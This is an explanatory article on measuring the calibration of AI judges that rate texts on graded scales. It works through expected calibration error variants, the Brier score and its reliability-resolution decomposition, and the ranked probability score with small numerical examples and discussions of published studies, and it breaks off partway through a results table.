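Gneiting and Resin provide a general definition that covers this case. Take any single number that summarises a forecast, such as its mean, its median or the probability of exceeding a threshold. The forecast is calibrated for that number if, among all cases where the number takes a given value, the same summary of the actual outcomes equals that value. For the mean, with $X$ as the judge's expected rating and $Y$ as the human rating, this becomes

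$$E[Y\mid X=x]=x.$$

If a judge's expected rating for a group of texts is 4.2, people's ratings of those texts should average 4.2. The mean calibration error is the average gap between the judge's expected rating and people's average rating across groups, weighted by group size.

In group A, the expected rating is 4.6 and the human average is 4.2, a gap of 0.4 points. In group B, they are 2.2 and 2.0, a gap of 0.2 points. The mean calibration error is 0.3 points, or 0.075 when divided by the four-point range of the 1-to-5 scale.

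Threshold ECE was also 0.075 because all the gaps in this data set are towards ratings that are too high. Within a group of texts that share one distribution, the gap in the mean equals the sum of the signed gaps at the four thresholds, so gaps in the same direction don't cancel. In group A, the threshold gaps are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.4.

When gaps cancel, the measures can give opposite results. If a judge is certain that every text deserves a 3, and people give half of them a 1 and half a 5, the mean calibration error is 0 because people's average rating is also 3. Threshold ECE is 0.5, and top-label ECE is 1, its worst possible value, because the judge is wrong about every text.

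Gneiting and Resin's definition also covers single-number forecasts, so researchers can use it for judges that output only a point score. In the ten-item data set, the scores of 5 and 2 compare with human averages of 4.2 and 2.0, for an average error of 0.4 points. But this test can be unfair to a judge that reports its most likely rating, because a score of 5 can match the human average only if people give every one of those texts a 5. If human ratings had followed the judge's distributions perfectly, the averages would have been 4.6 and 2.2, and the point scores would still have been off by 0.4 and 0.2 points.

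Comparing only the judge's overall average with the overall human average is a much weaker check, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low. Gneiting and Resin call this check unconditional calibration.

The method doesn't work for every summary of a distribution. Gneiting and Resin point out that even a perfect forecast can fail a calibration test for its variance or standard deviation. For example, a judge that is certain of every rating and always right has a standard deviation of 0 for every text, so all the texts fall into one group, and the human ratings in that group range from 1 to 5. The test would find a large gap even though the judge made no errors. The method is safe for means, medians and threshold probabilities, because Gneiting and Resin prove that a fully calibrated forecast passes the test for each of them.

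### A judge can pass three tests and still be miscalibrated

A judge is fully calibrated if people's ratings match the entire distribution it gives. For example, among texts to which the judge gives the distribution 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, people's ratings should split in those proportions. Gneiting and Resin construct a forecast with three possible outcomes that meets the threshold condition but not full calibration. The table presents this forecast as a judge that rates on a three-step scale and uses each distribution equally often.

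| Judge's probabilities for 1, 2, 3 | How often people give 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

The judge's probabilities are wrong in every row, yet threshold ECE is 0. In the first two rows, the judge assigns a probability of 0.75 to a rating of 2 or lower. People rate that low 90 percent of the time in the first row and 60 percent in the second, which averages to 75 percent, so the errors cancel. Class-wise ECE is 0 for the same reason. Top-label ECE is also 0, because the judge's confidence is always 0.5 and it is right half the time.

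Mean calibration error does detect the problem here, because the three rows have different expected ratings and so stay in separate groups. The expected ratings are 1.75, 2 and 2.25, and the corresponding human averages are 1.6, 2.3 and 2.1, so the error is 0.2 points.

Grouping texts by their whole distribution, as the ten-item example does, would remedy this but is rarely practical with real judges. Even with each probability rounded to the nearest tenth, a five-step scale allows about a thousand different distributions, and most of them would have few texts or none. Researchers use the simpler versions because these need much less data, but a low value on any one of them is only partial evidence of calibration.

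### What counts as right?

Top-label ECE requires a rule for when a point score counts as correct. For graded ratings, the rule can require an exact match or also accept a difference of one step, since a 4 is a reasonable answer when people gave a 5. If the confidence stays the same, the choice of rule can reverse the conclusion about the judge's calibration.

| Predicted probability | Event | Group A | Group B | ECE |
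|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the point score | Exact match | 0.7 against 0.4 | 0.6 against 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Confidence in the point score | Within one step | 0.7 against 0.8 | 0.6 against 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Total probability within one step | Within one step | 0.9 against 0.8 | 1.0 against 1.0 | 0.05 |

The judge is overconfident in the first row, where its average confidence is 0.65 and its accuracy is 0.5. In the second row, the same judge looks underconfident because its accuracy is 0.9.

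The second row is a mistake because it compares the judge's 0.7, which is its probability that people will give exactly a 5, with how often they give a 4 or a 5. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would appear miscalibrated under this comparison. If people's ratings had followed the judge's distributions exactly, they would have been within one step 90 percent of the time in group A and always in group B. The ECE would then have been (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3, worse than the flawed judge's 0.25.

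The third row fixes this by adding up the probabilities of all the ratings that count as right. For a score of 5 these are the probabilities of 4 and 5, and for a score of 2 they are the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3. By this measure, the judge is slightly overconfident about group A and correct about group B.

This correction requires the full rating distribution. When a judge reports only a score and a confidence, the prompt has to specify which event the confidence refers to. "How likely is it that an expert would give exactly this rating?" and "How likely is it that an expert would be within one point?" should get different answers, and each answer needs to be checked against the event in its question.

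### Reading a rating as a probability

A more serious error is to treat the rating itself as a confidence, for example by dividing it by five so that a 4 becomes 0.8. The rating describes the quality of the text, not how sure the judge is. If a judge is certain that a text is terrible and gives it a 1, dividing by five records its confidence as 0.2. Rescaling the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 would record it as 0.

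For the ten items, dividing the scores of 5 and 2 by five gives "confidences" of 1.0 and 0.4. Comparing these with the exact-match rates of 0.4 and 0.6 gives an ECE of 0.4. A judge that matched all ten human ratings would have an ECE of 0.38, which is only slightly better, because its average rating of 3.1 would become an average "confidence" of 0.62 while its accuracy would be 1. ECE computed this way depends mostly on how good the texts are. If all ten deserved a 1 and the judge gave them all a 1, its ECE would be 0.8.

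A legitimate calculation that looks similar rescales both the judge's scores and the human ratings to run from 0 to 1, then compares their averages within groups. The point scores become 1 and 0.25, the human averages become 0.8 and 0.25, and the average gap is 0.1, which is the mean calibration error of 0.4 points divided by the four-point range. This shows whether the judge's scores are too high or too low, but it can't show whether the judge is overconfident because it uses no probabilities.

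A rating can also be used to predict a separate yes-or-no event, such as whether a customer accepts the answer. But customers won't necessarily accept 80 percent of answers rated 4 out of 5, so the probability for each rating has to be estimated from data on that event.

### Using repeated votes as confidence

Potato, a data-labelling tool, automates running a judge several times and counting its ratings. Potato's *Judge Calibration* describes a workflow that uses the most common rating as the prediction and its share of the ratings as the confidence. People then label a sample of the items without seeing the judge's answers, and the software reports accuracy, agreement, ECE and a Brier score for each judge.

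The example setup uses five votes per item and ten bins for ECE. For rating scales, Potato adds mean absolute error and an agreement measure that accounts for the order of the ratings. But its ECE is still a top-label ECE. It scores the most common label as right or wrong, so a miss by one step counts as much as a miss by four.

The votes must be able to differ. Potato's documentation warns that at a temperature of 0, which removes randomness from a model's choice of words, all the samples are identical and the confidence is always 1. The ECE then equals the judge's error rate. A judge with 60 percent exact matches would get an ECE of 0.4, however uncertain its underlying probabilities were.

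Using only five votes also exaggerates confidence. The largest share of the votes tends to be higher than the largest underlying probability, because the winner is whichever rating happens to get the most votes. For a text in group B, where the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the winning share averages 0.66 over repeated sets of five votes. The effect is much stronger for a judge that guesses at random, picking each of the five ratings with a probability of 0.2. Its confidence is 0.2 only if all five votes differ, which happens about 4 percent of the time. Otherwise its confidence is at least 0.4. Using more votes reduces this bias.

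Even with unlimited votes, the vote share measures only how consistently the judge answers. A judge that always makes the same mistake gets a confidence of 1, and the mistake can be detected only by comparing its answers with human labels.

### Class-wise ECE in practice: the Bridge study

Maia Polo and colleagues used class-wise ECE to test Bridge, their method for correcting a judge's probabilities with a small number of human ratings. They tested six judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two models built for judging, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus-v2.

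One data set was BiGGen Bench, with 2,780 responses that people had rated on five levels. The other was a sample of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers. The judge predicted one of three outcomes for each Chatbot Arena question: a win for the first answer, a tie or a win for the second. The team took the GPT models' probabilities directly from their tokens. It ran each of the other judges 50 times per item, with written reasoning, and counted the results.

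Bridge assumes that each response has a position $z$ on a hidden line of quality and that human ratings depend on a set of cut-offs $\alpha_1<\dots<\alpha_{K-1}$ along that line:

$$P(\text{human rating}\le k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_k-z)}}.$$

The method first finds positions and cut-offs that reproduce the judge's own probabilities. It then uses the human ratings to estimate people's cut-offs and how much to stretch or shrink the positions. For example, if a response has position 0 and the judge's cut-off between 4 and 5 is at 1, the judge's probability of a 5 is 27 percent. If people's cut-off is at 2 instead, the corrected probability is 12 percent. On a five-level scale, this version estimates only five numbers, four cut-offs and one stretch, so it can work with few human ratings.

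The researchers held back 20 percent of each data set for testing and fitted the correction on 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 human-labelled items, repeating each fit with ten random selections. To measure calibration, they sorted the predicted probabilities for each rating into ten bins with equal numbers of items. They averaged the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies over the bins and then over the ratings. For BiGGen Bench, each bin held at most about 55 responses.

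Averaged over the six judges, the corrected probabilities had lower calibration error than the raw ones on both data sets. Accuracy and cross-entropy also improved. Cross-entropy penalises a judge for giving low probability to the rating people chose. Bridge did at least as well as a standard logistic regression fitted to the same labels, and clearly better on BiGGen Bench. Putting human-rated examples in the prompt helped much less. In the appendix's test with GPT-4o-mini, using up to 80 examples gave only slight gains over the raw judge.

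The direction of these results is convincing, but their size is harder to judge. The study shows calibration errors only in plots that average over all six judges, so readers can't tell how well calibrated any one judge was. The maximum possible error also differs between the two data sets, at 0.4 for five ratings and 0.67 for three outcomes, so equal errors would not mean equally good calibration. Finally, class-wise ECE ignores the order of the ratings. Using that order is the main idea behind Bridge's default version, so threshold ECE would have suited it better.

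The comparison also lacks a baseline that ignores the judge and gives every item the same probabilities, equal to how often people give each rating overall. Its class-wise ECE would be close to zero, and it could also beat an overconfident judge on cross-entropy. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using the judge's output better and how much from moving its probabilities towards the human averages.

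Bridge also depends on its assumptions about how judges differ from people. In a simulation in the appendix, the average error in the estimated human probabilities was 0.002 when those assumptions held. It rose to 0.025 when the researchers added a mild curve to the judge's bias and to 0.077 when they made the curve four times as strong.

All four versions of ECE group texts only by the judge's output, so opposite errors on different kinds of text can cancel. The same study provides evidence of this problem. Suppose a judge gives an expected rating of 4 to twenty replies, ten from each of two models, and people's average ratings are 3.5 for one model and 4.5 for the other. The mean calibration error is 0, even though the judge missed a one-point difference between the models.

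Maia Polo and colleagues found a pattern that could produce such errors. On both data sets, all six judges gave longer responses lower scores than people did, after allowing for other features such as formatting and tone. If GPT-4.1 has a 50 percent chance of giving a BiGGen Bench response at least a certain rating, that chance drops to about 40 percent for a response that people would rate the same but that is one standard deviation longer. For GPT-4.1-nano, it drops to about 30 percent. The researchers didn't vary length experimentally, so something that accompanies length could be responsible.

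A correction based only on the judge's probabilities can't remove this bias, because it treats a long and a short response identically if the judge gave both the same distribution. Adding length and other features to Bridge improved cross-entropy further on both data sets, although most of the improvement came from the simpler correction.

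## How is the Brier score computed for graded ratings?

The Brier score is the average of a penalty computed for each text, which depends on how far the judge's probabilities were from the rating people gave. Unlike every version of ECE, it doesn't require grouping texts before comparing probabilities with human ratings.

### Brier's formula

Forecasters can sometimes improve their marks by "playing the system", which means forecasting something other than what they believe because the marking scheme rewards it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasts that removes this incentive. For a judge with K possible ratings, it is

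$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability the judge gives to rating $k$ for text $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if people gave that rating and 0 if they didn't.

In group A of the ten-item data set, the judge gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5. If people rate a text 5, the judge's penalty is 0.1² + 0.2² + (0.7 − 1)² = 0.14. If they rate it 4, the penalty is 0.1² + (0.2 − 1)² + 0.7² = 1.14, and if they rate it 3, it is 1.34. In group B, the penalty is 1.26 for a 1, 0.26 for a 2 and 0.86 for a 3. The ten penalties add up to 6.8, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.68.

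The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. A judge scores 2 when it assigns a probability of 1 to one rating and people always choose another, because its probabilities for those two ratings are each off by 1.

For yes-or-no events, most researchers now use a shorter formula with only the probability of "yes":

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score now used for yes-or-no forecasts runs from 0 to 1 and is half of Brier's original score, which counts the same error once for "yes" and again for "no". Brier's example of ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original version and would score about 0.095 on the current one.

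A third convention, which Lane describes as modern usage, divides the original score by the number of categories, so 0.68 becomes 0.136. The worst possible value on a five-step scale is then 2/5, or 0.4, although Lane gives the range as 0 to 1. As with class-wise ECE, a longer scale lowers the maximum, so scores from scales of different lengths aren't comparable.

### Why honest probabilities score best

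The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The proof for a yes-or-no event takes one line. If the true probability is $q$ and the judge reports $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=p^2-2pq+q=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The judge's report affects only $(p-q)^2$, which is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise. For graded ratings, summing the same expression over the K ratings gives $\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2+\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$, which the judge can again minimise only by reporting the true distribution. This also makes the score a sensible target for training judges.

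Replacing the squared errors in the Brier score with absolute errors would make it improper, because a judge could then get a better expected score by exaggerating. Suppose people pass 70 percent of texts of a certain kind. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a judge that reports 0.7 for these texts has an expected score of 0.21, and one that reports 1 has 0.30. With absolute errors, their expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30.

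The Brier score for graded ratings must include the probability of every rating, because squaring only the distance between the chosen rating's probability and 1 can favor a judge that misreports its probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities of three ratings are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If only the chosen rating counts, a judge that reports these probabilities has an expected penalty of 0.406, while a judge that reports 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a lower expected penalty of 0.400. Under Brier's full formula, the expected penalties are 0.625 and 0.640, so the judge that reports the true probabilities scores better.

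### Six numbers with one name

A paper could report any of the six quantities in this table as the judge's "Brier score" on the ten-item data set. The last column gives the same quantities for a constant judge, which uses the overall shares of the human ratings as its probabilities for every text (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for ratings 1 to 5). Its point score is therefore always 2, with a confidence of 0.3, and its expected rating is always 3.1.

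| Quantity | The judge | Constant judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, Brier's formula | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| The same, divided by five | 0.136 | 0.156 |
| Confidence that the point score is right | 0.285 | 0.21 |
| Probability of a 4 or higher | 0.085 | 0.24 |
| Squared score error, point scores | 0.05 | 0.181 |
| Squared score error, expected ratings | 0.036 | 0.106 |

The Brier scores of 0.68 and 0.036 here are for the same judge on the same texts, but someone who read them in two different papers would assume that the judge with 0.036 was far better.

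The score for "4 or higher" is low because the question is easier. In group A the judge gave a 0.9 probability of passing, so the four texts that passed each added 0.01 to the total and the one that failed added 0.81. Group B added nothing, and the total of 0.85 divided by ten texts is 0.085. The judge's confusion between 4s and 5s, which accounts for much of the 0.68, doesn't affect this score. That's fine if only the pass mark matters.

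The score for confidence is the most misleading of the six, because the constant judge does better than the real one. It tests each judge on whether its own point score is right, so the event being predicted differs between judges. The constant judge is wrong 70 percent of the time and its confidence matches that, which makes its event fairly easy to predict. In an extreme case, a judge could rate every text in group A as a 1 and every text in group B as a 5, with a confidence of 0. All ten ratings would be wrong, and the Brier score would be a perfect 0. The score is proper for the confidence but doesn't reward choosing a good rating, so it needs to be reported with exact-match accuracy.

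### Squared score error

The last two rows use grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not probabilities of ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, rescaling divides each squared difference by 16, so the point scores' mean squared difference of 0.8 becomes 0.05.

Squared score error probably shares the Brier score's name because the two use the same formula. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that the binary Brier score is mathematically a mean squared error, but it compares a probability with an event. Squared score error instead compares one grade with another.

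If a judge reports the score $x$ for texts whose human ratings have mean $\mu$, its expected squared error is

$$E\bigl[(x-Y)^2\bigr]=(x-\mu)^2+\text{Var}(Y).$$

The best report is therefore the mean human rating, so a judge minimizes its expected error by reporting its expected rating. This is why switching from point scores to expected ratings lowers the error from 0.05 to 0.036, even though the probabilities the judge assigns to the ratings stay the same.

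The error depends only on the mean of the distribution. Here are three distributions the judge could have given to the texts in group A, all with an expected rating of 4.6.

| Distribution for group A | Squared score error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on 3, 0.2 on 4, 0.7 on 5 | 0.045 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 on 4, 0.6 on 5 | 0.045 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 on 1, 0.9 on 5 | 0.045 | 1.10 |

People never gave these texts a 1, so the third judge's 10 percent probability of a 1 is a bad mistake for anyone using the judge to catch terrible answers. Squared score error doesn't reflect this mistake, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants only average scores. Its advantage over the full Brier score is that it accounts for how far apart two ratings are.

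### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score of 0.68 could come from bad probabilities or from texts whose ratings are hard to predict. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate these two causes.

Start with a group of texts that all received the same distribution. Let $P_{gk}$ be the probability the judge gave to rating $k$ in group $g$, and $o_{gk}$ the share of the group's texts that people rated $k$. Since $y$ is always 0 or 1, its average squared distance from $P_{gk}$ is

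$$(P_{gk}-o_{gk})^2+o_{gk}(1-o_{gk}).$$

The first part is the judge's squared calibration error. The second is the spread of the human ratings within the group, which would remain whichever single distribution was used for the whole group.

That spread is usually smaller than the spread over the whole data set, because a good judge puts similar texts together. If $\bar o_k$ is the overall share of rating $k$, the average spread within groups equals $\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)$ minus the average of $(o_{gk}-\bar o_k)^2$. Putting the pieces together,

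$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\sum_k(P_{gk}-o_{gk})^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\sum_k(o_{gk}-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

A lower reliability term is better, despite its name, and 0 means perfect calibration. Resolution is higher when human ratings differ more between the judge's groups. Uncertainty depends only on the human ratings.

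For the ten items:

- **Reliability.** In group A the gaps between predicted and observed shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their squares add up to 0.14. In group B there are two gaps of 0.1, which give 0.02. The average is 0.08.
- **Resolution.** Group A's observed shares differ from the overall shares by 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.2 and 0.2, and the squares add up to 0.18. Group B's differences have the same sizes, so the average is also 0.18.
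- **Uncertainty.** One minus the sum of the squared overall shares is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78.

And 0.08 − 0.18 + 0.78 = 0.68, as it should. (The judge's class-wise ECE was also 0.08, but that is a coincidence, because the reliability term adds up squared gaps.)

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to get the same numbers by scoring three sets of forecasts. The judge's own distributions score 0.68. Replacing them with the shares observed in each group gives a recalibrated judge, which scores 0.60. The constant judge scores 0.78. Reliability is the amount by which recalibration lowers the judge's score, 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08. Resolution is the difference between the constant judge's score and the recalibrated judge's score, 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18. Uncertainty is the constant judge's score. The method also works for other scores and can be applied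 to the rest of the table of six.

| Quantity | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.780 | 0.680 |
| Confidence in the point score | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.285 |
| Probability of a 4 or higher | 0.005 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.085 |
| Squared score error, point scores | 0.020 | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.050 |
| Squared score error, expected ratings | 0.006 | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.036 |

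Most of the 0.68 is uncertainty, and the judge removed less than a quarter of that uncertainty. For the pass mark, the judge removed two thirds of the uncertainty. So the judge is good at telling passes from fails but poor at predicting the exact rating, which can't be seen from the two totals. The last two rows differ only in reliability, because the point score and the expected rating sort the texts into the same two groups.

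The weather scientists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but can't improve resolution. A developer who has enough human ratings to recalibrate either of two judges should probably choose the one with higher resolution.

Resolution doesn't depend on whether the judge's predictions point in the right direction. If the judge had swapped its distributions, giving group A the low ratings and group B the high ones, its resolution would still be 0.18, since the two groups would be just as distinct. The mistake would raise the reliability term to 0.82, for a Brier score of 1.42. The small resolution of 0.010 in the confidence row comes from this kind of reversal, because the judge was right less often when it was more confident.

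The split also depends on texts sharing a prediction. If every text has its own predicted distribution, which Lane notes is usual for algorithms, each group contains one text, resolution equals uncertainty, and the reliability term is the whole Brier score. Binning the predictions, as for ECE, and using each bin's average avoids this, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the original score. The terms in Siegert's three-forecast version add up exactly with any method of recalibration. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that a split computed on a sample overstates what recalibration could achieve. The 0.60 above came from fitting and testing the correction on the same ten ratings, so the score on new texts would almost certainly be worse.

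### Why a low Brier score does not prove good calibration

The constant judge is perfectly calibrated on these ten items. Its reliability term and all four versions of ECE are 0. It gives a 5 a probability of 0.2, and people give a 5 to 20 percent of the texts. Its confidence is 0.3, and it is right 30 percent of the time. Its expected rating equals the human average. But it can't tell the items apart, and its Brier score is 0.78. The real judge has a better Brier score, 0.68, although it is worse calibrated by every one of these measures.

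*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) remarks that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if nobody checks how informative they are. Brier had already warned that forecasts can match observed frequencies well without being useful, and that the most useful ones are usually those near 0 or 1. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill could do no better than say "30 percent" every time, for a score of 0.42. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19.

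Comparing Brier scores between data sets is even less safe. Hoessly built two models from US health survey data, one for osteoporosis, which 7 percent of people had, and one for smoking, which 26 percent did. He treated the models' probabilities as the truth, simulated outcomes from them thousands of times, and scored different predictions. Perfect predictions of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168. Predictions of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high for everyone had a median of 0.064. The biased predictions got the lower, and therefore better, score because osteoporosis is rare, which makes the outcome easy to predict for most people.

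The proof of propriety shows why the data can affect the score more than prediction errors do. Predicting 0.2 when the true probability is 0.1 adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected score. Raising the true probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.07, even if the prediction is perfect in both cases. A judge tested on texts that nearly all deserve a 5 will therefore tend to have a lower Brier score than an equally good judge tested on a mixed set.

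The Brier score has a related weakness with rare ratings. Hoessly repeats an example from earlier work in which an event has a true probability of 10 percent. A forecast of 0 has an expected score of 0.10, and a forecast of 25 percent has an expected score of 0.1125, where lower is better. If the event is a safety reviewer giving an answer the lowest rating, many people would rather have a judge that overestimates the probability than one that puts it at zero, but the second judge gets the better Brier score.

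A low Brier score limits how miscalibrated the predictions can be. The reliability term can't be larger than the Brier score, and for yes-or-no events ECE can't be larger than the square root of the Brier score. But this bound on ECE is often too high to be useful. The biased osteoporosis predictions have a Brier score of 0.064, so the bound is √0.064, or about 0.25, even though only 7 percent of people have the disease.

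Papers still blur the distinction between the Brier score and calibration. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the Brier score as a calibration metric on which 0 means perfect calibration and 1 complete miscalibration, though it adds that the score also includes accuracy. Both endpoints are right, but a perfectly calibrated judge can have almost any score between 0 and the uncertainty of its data. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) more cautiously limits the score to "relative assessment of calibration". Even a relative reading can fail, as the constant judge shows. It is safe when resolution stays the same, for example when a correction changes one judge's probabilities but keeps different predictions different, because any change in the Brier score is then a change in calibration.

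The usual way to compare judges across data sets is the Brier skill score, which divides a judge's improvement over a constant judge by the constant judge's score. For the full distribution this is 1 − 0.68/0.78, or 13 percent, and for a rating of 4 or higher it is 1 − 0.085/0.24, or 65 percent. A low skill score doesn't always mean a poor judge, because even an ideal judge will hardly beat the constant one if human ratings of similar texts vary a great deal. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect predictions of osteoporosis beat the constant forecast by a median of only 0.011, because the known facts about each person were of little use in predicting who had the disease.

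### Should a panel keep its weak judges?

The same split helps in deciding whether to keep only the most accurate judges when several grade the same texts. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping them all if some labelled data are available for recalibration.

Li used four benchmarks in which each item is a pair of answers and the better one is known. Each benchmark had 350 to 2,985 pairs and 38 to 174 judges, some of them reward models, which score answers for use in training. Li split each benchmark in half at random, a hundred times. Li used one half to estimate each judge's accuracy, combine the votes into a probability with more weight for better judges, and fit a three-parameter curve to recalibrate that probability. The other half was for testing. Li compared the full panel with the three, five or ten most accurate judges, keeping everything else the same.

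The main measure was log loss (cross-entropy), which is also a proper scoring rule. On RewardBench 2, the five most accurate judges had a log loss of 0.013, and the full panel of 174 had 0.006. The full panel also beat the top three and the top five on the other three benchmarks, by smaller margins. It lost its advantage only against the top ten on LLMBar, a test of instruction following.

The Brier scores for JudgeBench, in the binary version that runs from 0 to 1, show how the order reversed.

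| Panel on JudgeBench | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 judges | 0.229 | 0.018 |
| Top ten | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Top five | 0.159 | 0.034 |

This is expected in theory, because perfect recalibration brings the reliability term to 0, and extra votes can then only increase resolution or leave it unchanged. A judge that is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time, once the method has been trained to reverse its votes.

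The experimental figures are much harder to trust. Recalibrating the full panel on JudgeBench raised its accuracy from 74.1 to 99.9 percent. The recalibration curve uses only the panel's combined probability for each pair and hardly changes the order of the pairs, so it shouldn't be able to correct a quarter of the verdicts. It could if nearly all the labels were the same, for instance if the data recorded every pair as "the better answer won", because pushing every probability towards 1 would then be enough.

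Li also reports that some of the more flexible curves gave every pair the same probability and had a log loss of 0.001, the lowest value the method allows. A constant probability can reach that value on test pairs only if practically all of them have the same label, though Li attributes the result to overfitting. With such labels, the uncertainty term is about 0 and a constant judge gets an almost perfect Brier score. The full panel's advantage may then show only how easily the curve could push its probabilities towards 1.

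Li describes log loss and the Brier score as measuring calibration quality directly, although both include resolution. The study's labels are pairwise, so each verdict is right or wrong rather than graded. The theoretical argument carries over to a five-step scale because it applies to each rating's probability separately. It is an open question whether the full panel would score best on that scale in practice, because the method would have to learn how each judge uses all five ratings. That requires many more human labels than learning how often a judge picks the better of two answers.

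## Should a near miss cost less than a distant one?

If people rate a text 1, a judge that predicts 2 is closer than one that predicts 3, but both can get the same Brier score. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) illustrates this with a three-step scale and a true rating of 1. One forecast assigns probabilities of 1/4, 3/4 and 0 to ratings 1, 2 and 3, and the other assigns 1/4, 0 and 3/4. Both have a Brier score of (3/4)² + (3/4)² = 1.125.

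The ranked probability score (RPS), which the meteorologist Edward Epstein published in 1969, makes the distant miss more expensive. Like threshold ECE, it uses the judge's probability of a rating at or below each step $t$, but it compares that probability with the outcome for each text separately:

$$\text{RPS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{t=1}^{K-1}\bigl(F_i(t)-O_i(t)\bigr)^2,$$

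where $F_i(t)$ is that probability for text $i$, and $O_i(t)$ is 1 if people rated the text $t$ or lower and 0 if they didn't.

In the example, the forecast that leans towards a 2 has cumulative probabilities of 1/4 and 1. The outcomes are 1 and 1, so its RPS is (3/4)²/2 = 9/32. The forecast that leans towards a 3 has cumulative probabilities of 1/4 and 1/4, so it is wrong at both steps and scores 9/16, twice as much. (Galdran's paper prints 1/8 and 1/4, which don't follow from its own formula but have the same ratio.)

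Each squared term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, "will people rate this text $t$ or lower?" Reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score on every such question, so the RPS is proper. It is also strictly proper, meaning that any other report has a worse expected score, because the cumulative probabilities determine the probability of each rating.

### The RPS on the ten items

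For a text in group A, the judge's cumulative probabilities are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. If people give the text a 5, the RPS is (0.1² + 0.3²)/4 = 0.025. The RPS rises to 0.125 for a 4 and 0.325 for a 3. The Brier penalties for a 4 and a 3 were proportionally much closer, at 1.14 and 1.34.

The RPS over all ten texts is 0.105. The table splits it by cut-off and also shows the constant judge, which predicts the same thing for every text: the overall share of human ratings at each level.

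| Question | The judge | Constant judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 or lower? | 0.085 | 0.09 |
| Rated 2 or lower? | 0.085 | 0.24 |
| Rated 3 or lower? | 0.085 | 0.24 |
| Rated 4 or lower? | 0.165 | 0.16 |
| Average (RPS) | 0.105 | 0.1825 |

The AI judge beats the constant judge, which never reads the texts, by 42 percent on the RPS and 13 percent on the full Brier score. The gap is larger on the RPS because most of the AI judge's errors were only one step off. It is slightly worse than the constant judge at separating 5s from all other ratings.

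If a judge puts all its probability on its point score, its RPS equals its error in steps divided by $K-1$. If the judge in the example had done this with its point scores of 5 and 2, its RPS would have been 0.6/4 = 0.15, which is one minus its closeness of 0.85. Its actual distributions have a lower RPS, so giving some probability to other scores improved its result.

Some papers leave out the division by $K-1$, which would turn 0.105 into 0.42. Like threshold ECE, the average treats all steps between adjacent ratings as equal. A team can give more weight to a cut-off that matters more to them, and the score stays proper as long as no weight is negative.

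### Galdran's removal test

Galdran wanted researchers who grade medical images to use the RPS instead of the Brier score, and tested both on a neural network's predictions for two data sets. One had heart scans in three grades of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. The other had photographs of retinas in five grades of diabetic eye disease, with 53,576 images in the test set.

In the test, Galdran sorted the predictions by score, removed the worst ones step by step, and measured how well the network's most likely grades matched the true grades on the remaining images. The measures were quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK) and expected cost, which both penalise distant errors more than near ones. Galdran summarised each run by the area under the resulting curve. A better sorting score should give a larger area for QWK and a smaller one for expected cost.

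| Score used for sorting | Heart: QWK | Heart: cost | Retina: QWK | Retina: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 13.46 | 3.76 | 17.36 | 2.84 |
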